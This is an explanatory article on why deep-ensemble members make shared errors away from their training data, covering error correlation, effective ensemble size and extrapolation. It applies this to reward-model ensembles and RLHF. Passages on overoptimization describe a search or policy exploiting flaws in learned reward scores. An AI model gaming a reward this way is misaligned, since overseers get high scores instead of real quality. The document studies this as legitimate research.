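# Why deep ensembles agree on wrong predictions far from their training data

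## What is a deep ensemble, and why is disagreement among its members read as uncertainty?

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that are trained separately on the same task and then used together. The ensemble's answer is usually the average of its members' predictions. The spread of the predictions around that average, called disagreement, serves as a measure of uncertainty. The narrower the spread, the more reason there is to rely on the answer.

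Deep ensembles address a well-known weakness of single networks. A classifier trained to read handwritten digits will also label a picture of a letter as a digit, often with high probability, and nothing in its output marks the input as unusual. People who want to use such a network in medicine or in a car need some signal that an input is outside what it was trained to handle. Training the network several times and comparing the predictions is about the simplest way to get that signal.

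### The recipe

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the standard version. Each network outputs a probability distribution instead of a single answer. To predict a number, for instance, it outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². The training loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The ensemble has M such networks, with M = 5 as the recommended default, and they train independently, so they can run in parallel. A classifier ensemble averages its members' probabilities, while an ensemble that predicts a number uses the mean and variance of a mixture of its members' M normal distributions. The original recipe also included optional adversarial training (extra examples, shifted slightly in the direction that most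 raises the loss), which helped on some datasets but not on others.

The members of a deep ensemble are trained separately, but they differ only in their random initial weights and the random order in which they see the training examples. They share the same architecture, training data and loss. Older ensemble methods often used bagging, which trains each model on its own random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse, so they trained every member on the full dataset. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) reports that several recent studies in medical image segmentation use the term more loosely, for cross-validation models that were each trained on a different part of the data.

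Ensemble members have even more in common when they are language models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built each ensemble from copies of one pretrained network. The members differed only in the initial weights of their small output layer and in the order of the training data.

### Noise in the data and lack of data

A prediction can be uncertain for two quite different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself: as Hofman, Damke and colleagues explain in *probly* (2026), someone who knew the true probabilities exactly would still be unable to predict the outcome with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge, and more data can in principle reduce it. For a numerical prediction, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep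 learning*, write the total variance at an input x as a sum of the two:

Var[y | x] = (1/M) Σ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))²

Both sums run over the M members, and μ̄ is the average of their means. The first term is the average noise the members predict. The second is the variance of their means, which measures their disagreement and represents epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five networks predict the strength of a concrete mix, and each estimates a noise variance of 9. For a familiar kind of mix, their means are 39, 40, 41, 42 and 43. The average is 41, the disagreement term is 2 and the total variance is 11. For an unfamiliar mix, the means are 20, 31, 38, 55 and 61. The average is again 41, so an engineer who looked only at the average would treat the two mixes alike, but the disagreement term is now 229.

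The split between the two terms depends on the model. Variation caused by the temperature at which the concrete cured looks like noise if nobody records that temperature, but a model that has it as an input can learn its effect from more data. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call the split a modelling convention.

Ensemble members should disagree more where training data are lacking. Training pushes every member towards the right answers on the training examples, so members should agree near those examples whatever weights they started from. Farther away, functions that fit the examples equally well can give different answers, and which function a member learns depends on its seed. On this view, the members are a small sample of the functions that fit the data, and their spread shows how much the data leave undetermined. In an encouraging early test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained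 ensembles on handwritten digits and found that the predicted probabilities for images of letters grew flatter as they added members. But the argument assumes that varying the seed produces a fair sample of the possible functions, and nothing in the training recipe guarantees that.

### How ensembles earned their reputation

Much of the reputation of deep ensembles comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which compared ensembles of ten networks with a plain network and several other methods. These included rescaling a network's confidence using held-out data, and dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time. The tasks covered images, newsgroup posts and 37 million ad-click records. The researchers shifted the test data by increasing amounts, for example by applying 16 kinds of image distortion at five strengths each and by replacing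 a growing share of the categorical entries in the ad data with random ones. Ensembles did best on most measures, and their advantage tended to be larger under heavier shift. Five members were enough for most of the gain.

In the same comparison, the uncertainty estimates of every method, including ensembles, got worse as the shift grew. On the digit task, most methods gave confident predictions for images that showed no digit.

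Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, later tested whether disagreement explains the benefits of ensembles. They split an ensemble's uncertainty about an image into the disagreement and the average uncertainty of the single members, much as in the formula above. Members did disagree more on shifted images. But among images with the same average single-member uncertainty, disagreement was almost identical for familiar and shifted ones. In these tests, disagreement therefore added little information about the shift beyond what the members' individual outputs already contained, and a larger single network could match the ensemble's benefits. Ovadia and colleagues, however, had doubled the width of their single networks and seen no such improvement under medium or heavy shift, so these two papers do not settle how easily a larger network can replace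 an ensemble. The shifted images that Abe and colleagues used also still showed the classes of object that the networks had learned, which makes them a fairly mild test.

Gillis and Trappenberg still describe deep ensembles as the "de facto gold standard" and give them the top rating both for spotting unfamiliar inputs and for calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. They add that the lead narrows once the individual members are well calibrated, and that an ensemble of M members needs M times the training of a single network. In a 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, a deep ensemble clearly beat a single network at telling ordinary ImageNet photographs from pictures of textures and wildlife, but the single network was highly competitive when the task was to abstain on inputs the model would get wrong.

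In all these tests a researcher chose the unfamiliar inputs without regard to the model's predictions, but in many applications the inputs are chosen based on those predictions.

### Using an ensemble to choose

A surrogate is a learned model used in place of a true score that is expensive or impossible to obtain. Usually, an engineer fits the surrogate to a fixed set of past measurements and then searches for the input with the highest predicted value. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) formalizes this setting. The best designs may well lie where the measurements are sparse. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) identifies this as the key difficulty of the field, because the search can end up in regions where the surrogate is unreliable.

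A reward model stands in for human judgement of a language model's responses. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns a score r such that the probability that they prefer y₂ to y₁ is logistic(r(y₂) − r(y₁)), where the logistic function turns any number into a probability. A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Since only the difference matters, two reward models can make identical predictions about every comparison even if their scores differ by a constant on each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that taking the minimum or median of such models' scores would be meaningless, and they add a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

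There are two common ways to put the scores to use. Best-of-n draws n responses from the language model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy, so that it produces high-scoring responses directly. RLHF maximizes

average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started from, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over responses y that the new policy produces to prompts x. It is zero if nothing has changed, and a value of 1 means that the new policy typically gives its own responses about 2.7 times the probability that the old one gave them. People often call it a distance, although,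 as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, it lacks the formal properties of one. For best-of-n the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.8 for n = 16 and to 8.4 for n = 12,500, the largest n that Coste and colleagues could afford.

Larger values mean harder optimization, which past some point tends to become overoptimization, where the learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The KL penalty limits this by keeping the policy near its starting point, but it does so whether or not the reward model is right about the new responses. An ensemble can be more selective, restraining optimization only where its members disagree.

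Three common ways to combine the members' scores into one are to take the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the spread. Coste and colleagues measure the spread by the variance, and Eisenstein and colleagues by the standard deviation. Taking the minimum or the penalized mean is called conservative aggregation, because disagreement among the members lowers the result.

Some invented scores show what each rule does. Response A is decent, with a true quality of 1, and responses B and C are worthless, with a true quality of 0.

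| Response | True quality | Scores of the five members | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no mistake | 1 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| B: one member's mistake | 0 | −0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 6.0 | 1.24 | −0.1 | −1.14 |
| C: a mistake all five make | 0 | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.00 | 2.8 | 2.86 |

The mean wrongly picks B over A, because a single large error is enough to raise B's average above A's. The two conservative rules pick A by a wide margin. The minimum works as long as at least one member does not overrate the bad response, though Coste and colleagues warn that such a cautious rule can reduce performance somewhat.

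If we add response C, all three rules select it. A heavier penalty would not help, because rows A and C have the same spread, 0.14, so any multiple of it lowers both scores equally. Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues show an off-topic reply that one reward model rated highly but the ensemble marked down, and a long-winded reply that every member rated highly even though it failed to answer the question.

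### The condition the method depends on

Ensembling works only if the members make different errors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of learned stand-ins for engineering simulations, points out that disagreement is measured without comparing the new input to the training inputs. It therefore detects an unfamiliar input only if the members respond to it differently, and members that have converged on similar solutions give a narrow spread even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. Adding more members of the same kind does not fix this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that when reward models share a bias, a growing ensemble converges to the policy that the biased average favours.

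A small case of this appeared in the first experiments, when Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to their digit classifiers. The members agreed most on "I", which looks like a 1, so their agreement is easy to understand and perhaps even reasonable. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a case that is harder to excuse. In ensembles of networks that work on graph-structured data, members with independent random starts converged to very similar predictions, and they kept agreeing under shifted inputs, where their errors grew. Members can all reach the same wrong answer away from the training data, even though no example there forces them towards one answer.

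## What does a shared error do to an ensemble's accuracy and to its disagreement?

Members of a deep ensemble train separately from independent random seeds. For a fixed training set and input, each prediction depends only on that member's seed, so the predictions are independent draws from one distribution and their errors are uncorrelated. But if the distribution's centre is wrong, the predictions all scatter around the same wrong value.

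Let q(x) be the true value at input x, fⱼ(x) the prediction of member j, and m(x) the average prediction over all the seeds one could have used. The error of member j splits into two parts:

eⱼ(x) = [m(x) − q(x)] + [fⱼ(x) − m(x)] = c(x) + uⱼ(x)

The first part, c(x), is the shared error, and the second, uⱼ(x), is the member-specific error. At a single input, c(x) is just a number, but across many inputs it makes the members' errors correlated. Where c(x) is large and positive, all the members tend to predict too high, and where it is negative, they tend to predict too low. One member's error therefore helps predict another's, even though neither network influenced the other.

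Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, made the same point about systems in which several programmers separately write a program to one specification and the programs then vote on the output. To illustrate, suppose two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is ½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.6² = 0.26, because the condition affects both coins. An input's difficulty similarly affects all the programs, so they fail independently only if every input is equally hard for them.

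The gap can be far larger than with the coins. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the designers want the majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. Five programs are enough if they fail independently, but it takes seventeen if a small share of the inputs causes all the failures. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review for engineers, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reject the assumption of independent failures as untenable.

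The spread of a deep ensemble's predictions over seeds estimates how much uⱼ(x) varies, but gives no information about c(x), which moves all the predictions together. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) distinguish two sources of variation in a retrained network's predictions, a new seed and a new sample of training data. A deep ensemble reflects only the variation from the seed. This was the larger share in their classification experiments, which helps explain why ensembles do as well as they do. But their theory rules out a lasting shared error, because it assumes that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the truth exactly and that there are enough data to come close to it.

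Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained a deep ensemble on an invented curve that oscillates quickly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth on the right. Regularization, which favors simpler functions during training, kept the networks from following the oscillations. Their predictions on the left were systematically wrong, but the members disagreed little there. Their noise estimates there were also too high because they included part of the networks' own error. A user would wrongly conclude that more data could not help.

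### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Suppose that over some set of inputs each member's error averages zero and has variance σ², and that the average correlation between pairs of members' errors is ρ. With J members, the variance of a mean of J errors contains J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, all divided by J²:

Var(ē) = (1/J²) [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

As J grows, the first term in the last bracket vanishes and the second approaches ρ. Averaging therefore removes the member-specific error and leaves the shared error, which has variance ρσ².

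An older identity gives the disagreement. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that on every single input

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − disagreement

To check it, write each member's error as ē + (eⱼ − ē), square it and average over the members. The cross term drops out because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. Averaging the identity over inputs gives Var(ē) = σ² − E[D], where D is the disagreement, and so

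E[D] = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The error of the ensemble's mean and the disagreement among its members always add up to σ². If individual members stay equally accurate while their errors become more correlated, the error of the mean rises by as much as the disagreement falls.

Krogh and Vedelsby noted that large disagreement implies a large average error among the members, because the squared error of the mean cannot be negative, but that small disagreement does not imply that they are accurate. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that the identity is the standard split of error into bias and variance, taken over the trained networks instead of all the networks one might have trained.

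It is often easier to think in terms of the effective ensemble size, the number of members with independent errors that would give the same error variance:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) use all three formulas to study reward models and other automated judges. They trace the formula for effective size to survey sampling, where a pollster learns less from interviewing ten people in one household than from interviewing ten strangers. An ensemble's effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many members it has.

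The table gives the values for five members with σ = 1.

| Error correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective ensemble size | Ceiling with unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With five members, raising ρ from 0 to 0.8 more than quadruples the error variance of the mean, while the disagreement falls to a fifth of its value. Someone who took the standard deviation of the predictions as a typical error would expect an error of 0.89 at ρ = 0 and get 0.45. At ρ = 0.8, they would expect 0.40 and get 0.92. The two figures match only at ρ = 0.375. Going from five members to a hundred at ρ = 0.8 lowers the error variance only from 0.84 to 0.80.

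This example unrealistically holds the accuracy of single members fixed. Far from the training data, members usually also get worse individually, so σ² grows, and disagreement can grow with it. If ρ were the same everywhere, disagreement would grow in proportion to the squared error of the mean. Disagreement would then rank inputs correctly by error, and multiplying it by a constant would give a usable error estimate. Something like this probably happens when ensembles work well. When Krogh and Vedelsby fitted five small networks to a square wave, disagreement followed the error closely, though not perfectly. In a second test, they added training examples one at a time, each time picking the input with the most disagreement from 800 random ones. The ensemble learned the function better this way than from randomly chosen examples.

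Disagreement can be a misleading guide to error when ρ differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the member-specific error has variance 0.2 everywhere, while the shared error has variance 0.05 near the training data and 3.8 far from it. The correlation ρ is then 0.2 near the data and 0.95 far away. With five members, the expected disagreement is 0.16 in both places, but the error variance of the ensemble mean is 0.09 near the data and 3.84 far from it. A developer who measured ρ on held-out data from the familiar region would find a low correlation and have no warning of the larger error far away.

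The formulas also assume that errors average zero over the inputs. If every member's prediction is too high by the same constant everywhere, the average squared error of the ensemble mean increases by the square of that constant, but disagreement does not change. Such a constant does not affect the choice between candidates, because it raises every score equally. A shared error that varies between candidates can change which one is chosen.

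### What a search does with the remaining error

In best-of-n, the selection rule favours candidates that the ensemble overrates, so the largest errors matter more than the typical ones. Afrin and Shihab bound the damage. Let K be the number of candidates (the n of best-of-n) and ēₖ the error of the ensemble's mean score on candidate k. The ensemble cannot overrate the winner by more than the largest of the K errors, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. The expected value of that largest error is at most

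√(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm and v is the error variance of the mean, if the errors are normal.

The proof takes three steps. For any positive number λ,

exp(λ E[max ēₖ]) ≤ E[exp(λ max ēₖ)] ≤ Σ E[exp(λ ēₖ)] ≤ K exp(λ²v/2)

The first inequality holds because the exponential function is convex, and the second because the largest of several positive numbers is no larger than their sum. The third follows from the main assumption, that the errors are sub-Gaussian. Roughly, this means that very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ bounds the expected maximum by (log K)/λ + λv/2, and choosing λ to minimize this bound gives √(2v log K). The candidates' errors need not be independent.

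With K = 1,000 and the five members from the table, the bound is 1.7 at ρ = 0 and 3.4 at ρ = 0.8. Increasing the number of candidates from a thousand to a million multiplies the bound by only 1.4. The expected loss of true quality, compared with the best candidate in the pool, is at most twice the bound.

These are upper limits, and the average outcome is milder. Suppose that true quality is also normally distributed, with standard deviation 1, and independent of the errors. The ensemble then overrates its choice out of 1,000 candidates by about 0.6 on average at ρ = 0 and by about 2.0 at ρ = 0.8. The true quality of its choice averages 3.0 at ρ = 0 and 2.4 at ρ = 0.8, compared with 3.2 for the best candidate in the pool. In simulations of this kind with up to 32 candidates, Afrin and Shihab found that the average overrating never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality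 never exceeded 12%.

In this simple model, more search always helps, even at ρ = 0.8. The ensemble increasingly overrates its choices, but their true quality keeps rising too. Overoptimization requires errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution, or a search that moves to places where the shared error is larger. The bound assumes that neither happens. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that the errors' variances and correlations do not establish that their tails are thin. They extend the result to searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next, but only if the same limit on the errors still holds given the search's history. A search breaks this condition if it finds a flaw in the scores and then proposes more candidates that exploit it. They state that their guarantee does not cover policy training in which this can happen, so it leaves out much of RLHF.

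Response C in the earlier table of invented scores showed that conservative aggregation does not remove a shared error, and a line of algebra explains why. Taking the minimum over members gives

min(q + c + u₁, …, q + c + u_J) = q + c + min(u₁, …, u_J)

and c is still there at full strength. The same goes for the median, and for the mean minus any multiple of the spread, because the spread depends only on the u terms. All these rules have one property in common: adding a constant to every member's score adds that constant to the result.

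The minimum can do slightly worse than the mean. With five members and normal errors, taking the minimum lowers every candidate's score by the same amount on average, so this shift doesn't change their order. The minimum is also noisier, with an error variance of 0.89 at ρ = 0.8, compared with 0.84 for the mean. It does better than the mean when only one member makes a mistake, as in response B. In Afrin and Shihab's test on real judges, no aggregation rule clearly picked better responses than the plain mean.

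### Why the members' scores cannot reveal it

A natural next thought is that a cleverer statistic might detect the shared error in the pattern of scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can. Each score is the true quality plus an error, q + eⱼ. Take any function h of the input, and suppose that the true quality were q + h instead of q, and every member's error eⱼ − h instead of eⱼ. The scores would be

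(q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ

which is what they were before. Anything one could calculate from the scores, including disagreement, is also the same as before, yet the shared error has changed by h. (The proof in the paper requires h to average zero over the candidates, so that the errors keep their zero average.)

A response that deserved a 3 could therefore have received the same scores as the worthless response C. Since h can be any such function over the whole range of candidates, it does not help to score more of them, train more members, or fit a better statistical model to the members' scores. Telling such cases apart requires either a measurement of true quality or an assumption about how errors behave.

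A logical check can sometimes detect shared errors without labelled data. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) pairs each claim with its opposite, for example "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" with "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". If two language models both accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the rate of shared errors. The check misses a shared error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

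After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes too often, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the text answers of 15 open-weight models. They add that it is weakest for a model trained to answer such pairs consistently, because that model rarely contradicts itself even when it is wrong. The check can't be used on many surrogates because their outputs, such as the predicted strength of a concrete mix, have no logical opposite.

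### Measuring shared error with an outside judge

Researchers usually get an outside measurement from a stronger model that is not in the ensemble. They subtract its score from each member's score and treat the result as that member's error. But the stronger model also makes mistakes. If its score is q + η, member j's apparent error is eⱼ − η. Every member's apparent error contains the same −η, so the stronger model's noise looks exactly like an error that all the members share.

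A judge's errors can make members' errors look much more correlated than they are. If five members have independent errors of variance 1, and the judge's errors are independent of theirs with variance 0.5, each member's apparent error variance is 1.5 and the apparent covariance between any two members is 0.5. The apparent correlation is therefore 0.33 instead of 0, and the apparent effective ensemble size is 2.1 instead of 5. Disagreement is still 0.8, because subtracting the same number from every score does not change their spread. A low measured effective size is therefore weaker evidence of shared error than it seems, unless true quality was measured well.

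A study can also make the opposite mistake. If the outside judge was trained on the same data as the members and has the same shared error c, subtracting its score removes c from the members' apparent errors, so their errors look independent when they are not. The direction of a study's bias depends on how its judge relates to its members.

Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside judges whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the members' errors. They compute the apparent errors twice, once with each judge, and take the covariance between the two sets. The judges' noise drops out on average, since neither judge's errors correlate with anything in the other set. In simulation, this recovered the true error variance of the ensemble mean, 0.625, to within 0.002, however noisy the judges were. The difficulty is finding two such judges. The method is most credible when they work in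 quite different ways, such as an exact checker of mathematical answers and a held-out model, and least credible when they are two related language models.

### When every member fails at once

A further limit concerns ρ itself. For a panel that gives right or wrong answers, one often wants to know how likely it is that all the members are wrong together. With two members, their error rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation ρ settle the matter. As Gorbett and colleagues write it, the probability that both fail is

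p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one member errs 10% of the time and the other 5%. Both are wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and in about 2.5% if the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3. The maximum is 5%, reached when the first member is wrong every time the second one is.

With three or more members, pairwise correlations no longer determine the answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives two cases with three members that no pairwise statistic can tell apart:

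| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that no member is wrong | 1/4 | 0 |
| Exactly one is wrong | 0 | 3/4 |
| Exactly two are wrong | 3/4 | 0 |
| All three are wrong | 0 | 1/4 |
| Error rate of each member | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability that a given pair is wrong together | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In both cases ρ is zero and the effective ensemble size is 3. Yet the members never all fail in case A, while in case B they all fail a quarter of the time. Which case is better also depends on how the answers are combined. Someone who could always tell which member to trust would prefer case A, because they would never be wrong. A majority vote does better in case B, where it is wrong a quarter of the time, compared with three quarters in case A.

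Extrapolating from pairwise correlations can underestimate the probability that all members fail, and the problem gets worse in larger pools. Chen considers a model in which all members fail on the same fixed share of questions and err independently on the rest. Suppose that share is 5%, and each member gets 20% of the other questions wrong. The average pairwise correlation is then only 0.17, but the probability that all members fail never drops below 5%, however many there are. The usual way to extrapolate assumes that the errors come from underlying normal variables, and its estimate of this probability falls towards zero as the pool grows.

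Chen found a gap of this kind when 67 language models from 21 providers answered the same 330 competition mathematics problems. All of the models were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. The predicted rate was 2.1% using the average correlation and 2.3% using each pair's own correlation. The prediction matched the observed rate for random pairs of models but fell steadily further short as the pool grew. With only 17 such problems, the 95% interval for the true rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen also warns that putting the ordinary correlation of right-or-wrong answers into the normal model without first converting it makes the gap look like a factor of 32 instead of about 2.5.

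When 79 graduate-level science questions were in multiple-choice form, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the answer options, all 18 models tested failed on 10 of the 79. Lucky guesses may explain the difference, because with four options and many models, some model is likely to pick the right answer by chance. A multiple-choice benchmark can therefore make a panel's errors look more varied than they would be in open-ended work.

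Joint failures matter especially for the minimum rule, which overrates a response only if every member does. Even a perfectly measured error correlation isn't enough to determine how often that happens. Chen recommends counting joint failures directly on a sample of questions with known answers and putting a confidence interval around the count. Even zero joint failures in 130 questions is consistent with a true rate of about 3%. The count also applies only to questions like those in the sample, and nothing restricts an optimizer that seeks high scores to such questions.

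## Why do networks started from different random weights extrapolate in the same way?

Many functions fit the training examples equally well but give different predictions elsewhere, and training finds only a narrow range of them. The architecture, labels and learning method, which all ensemble members share, determine much of what a network predicts far from its training data. The random seed affects only the rest, which can be very little.

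### Straight lines beyond the data

The most common unit in the networks discussed here is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. A finite network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions, with one such function on each. An input that moves away from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there the output changes at a constant rate.

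*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows how this makes a classifier overconfident. A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. At a large distance t along a ray, the score of class k is aₖ + bₖt. The class with the largest slope leads every other class by a margin that grows linearly with t, so its probability tends to 1. This holds in almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have the same linear part in the region. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only means that the classifier reaches the same confidence farther along the ray.

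Far from the training data, ensemble members with different leading classes clearly disagree, but members that share a leading class give it nearly the same probability. Suppose the margin between two classes grows by 0.44 per unit of distance in one member and by 0.56 in another. At distance 4, they give the leading class probabilities of 0.85 and 0.90. At distance 20, both give it more than 0.999, although the margins still grow at different rates.

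Other architectures extrapolate differently. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, which adds up bumps centred on the training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from those examples. The members of an ensemble of such networks would also agree there, but their shared prediction would be uncertain.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the straight line begins just outside the training range, close enough to matter in practice. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that range. The fit was nearly perfect (R² above 0.99), and the pattern held across depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. They also proved that, for very wide two-layer networks, the slope along a ray approaches a limit that depends on the direction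 and the training data.

Such networks can extrapolate correctly only if the true function is nearly linear along each ray. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They did well on linear functions if the training data covered all directions, but much worse if one input was constant throughout the training data or some inputs always had the same sign. Networks with tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends, extrapolated tanh functions well and other functions badly. The type of unit, which is the same in every ensemble member, therefore largely determines the shape of the extrapolation.

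### How disagreement can rise too slowly

In an invented example, an ensemble of five ReLU networks closely fits data from the curve x − x²/4 for x between 0 and 1. At x = 1 the true curve has height 0.75 and slope 0.5. The networks also have height 0.75 there, with slopes of 0.44, 0.47, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.56, and they continue in straight lines beyond it. At x = 4 they predict values from 2.07 to 2.43, but the true value is 0.

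Rewriting the true curve around x = 1 gives

x − x²/4 = 0.75 + 0.5(x − 1) − (x − 1)²/4

The average prediction matches the first two terms exactly but omits the third, so the ensemble's error is (x − 1)²/4. The standard deviation of the predictions is the standard deviation of the slopes times the distance, or 0.042(x − 1).

| x | True value | Average prediction | Error | Standard deviation | Error divided by standard deviation |
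|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.13 | 17.7 |
| 10 | −15.00 | 5.25 | 20.25 | 0.38 | 53.0 |

Both disagreement and error rise with distance, but error rises faster. A test that checks only whether disagreement is higher on unfamiliar inputs would miss this. Multiplying the standard deviation by 5.9 gives the right error at x = 2 but only a ninth of it at x = 10. Noisier or sparser data near x = 1 would make the slopes vary more and increase the disagreement everywhere, but it would still grow only in proportion to x − 1.

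Now suppose an engineer uses this ensemble to find the best x between 0 and 4. The true maximum is at x = 2, where the curve reaches 1. The average prediction keeps rising, so the search ends at x = 4, where the true value is 0. Taking the minimum over members doesn't help, because the lowest of the five lines also rises. Subtracting k standard deviations from the mean gives a line with slope 0.5 − 0.042k, which rises until k reaches about 12. Above that, the line falls and the search ends at x = 1, the edge of the data. No value of k leads the search to x = 2, because none of the members' predictions bend where the true curve does.

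### Drift towards one constant

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot move outward along a ray forever, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as images or texts become less familiar, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant. This constant is close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. That best prediction is the average training label for a network trained on squared error, and the frequency of each class in the training set for an ordinary classifier. A network that predicts both a mean and a variance drifts towards the mean and variance of all the training labels.

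Kang and colleagues saw this drift on eight datasets, including sketches of familiar objects, product reviews by new users and skin images from other countries. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a small classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the predictions tended to be to the constant.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's later layers, whose weights respond mainly to a few directions in which the training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input produces less signal in those directions, and the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input. When they calculated a trained network's output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, the result was close to the best constant.

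They studied single networks, but the result extends to ensembles because the best constant depends on the training labels and the loss, not on the seed. If all the members' predictions approach that constant as inputs become less like the training data, their disagreement must eventually shrink.

The harm this does depends on the type of output. In a classifier, the class frequencies are usually spread over many classes, so the averaged probabilities still show doubt. This may partly explain why Abe and colleagues found that disagreement added little to the uncertainty of the individual members. In a network that predicts a variance, the doubt appears in the noise term, where a user could mistake it for randomness in the outcome. A network trained on squared error outputs only a prediction, with no measure of doubt. Five such networks that estimate people's ages from photographs could all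 return the average age in the training set for a badly blurred picture, with hardly any spread.

The constant can also be used to make networks cautious far from their training data, even when they all agree. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each action in a task where the reward was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is −3.5, so a network whose predictions drift towards the averages will abstain. On four image datasets, these networks abstained more often as the images shifted further from the training data, while ordinary classifiers almost never abstained.

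Drift towards an average score is also fairly harmless in a search, because the optimizer selects for high scores. But Kang and colleagues found exceptions to this drift. When they altered images of digits in the direction that most increased a classifier's loss, the predictions moved away from the constant, and the internal signals were stronger than for ordinary digits. They suggest that the optimization aligned the images with the network's weights. A search for high-scoring designs also follows a network's output, so it may avoid the drift for the same reason. In another exception, speckled noise on photographs of faces led networks to predict higher ages, perhaps because they had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

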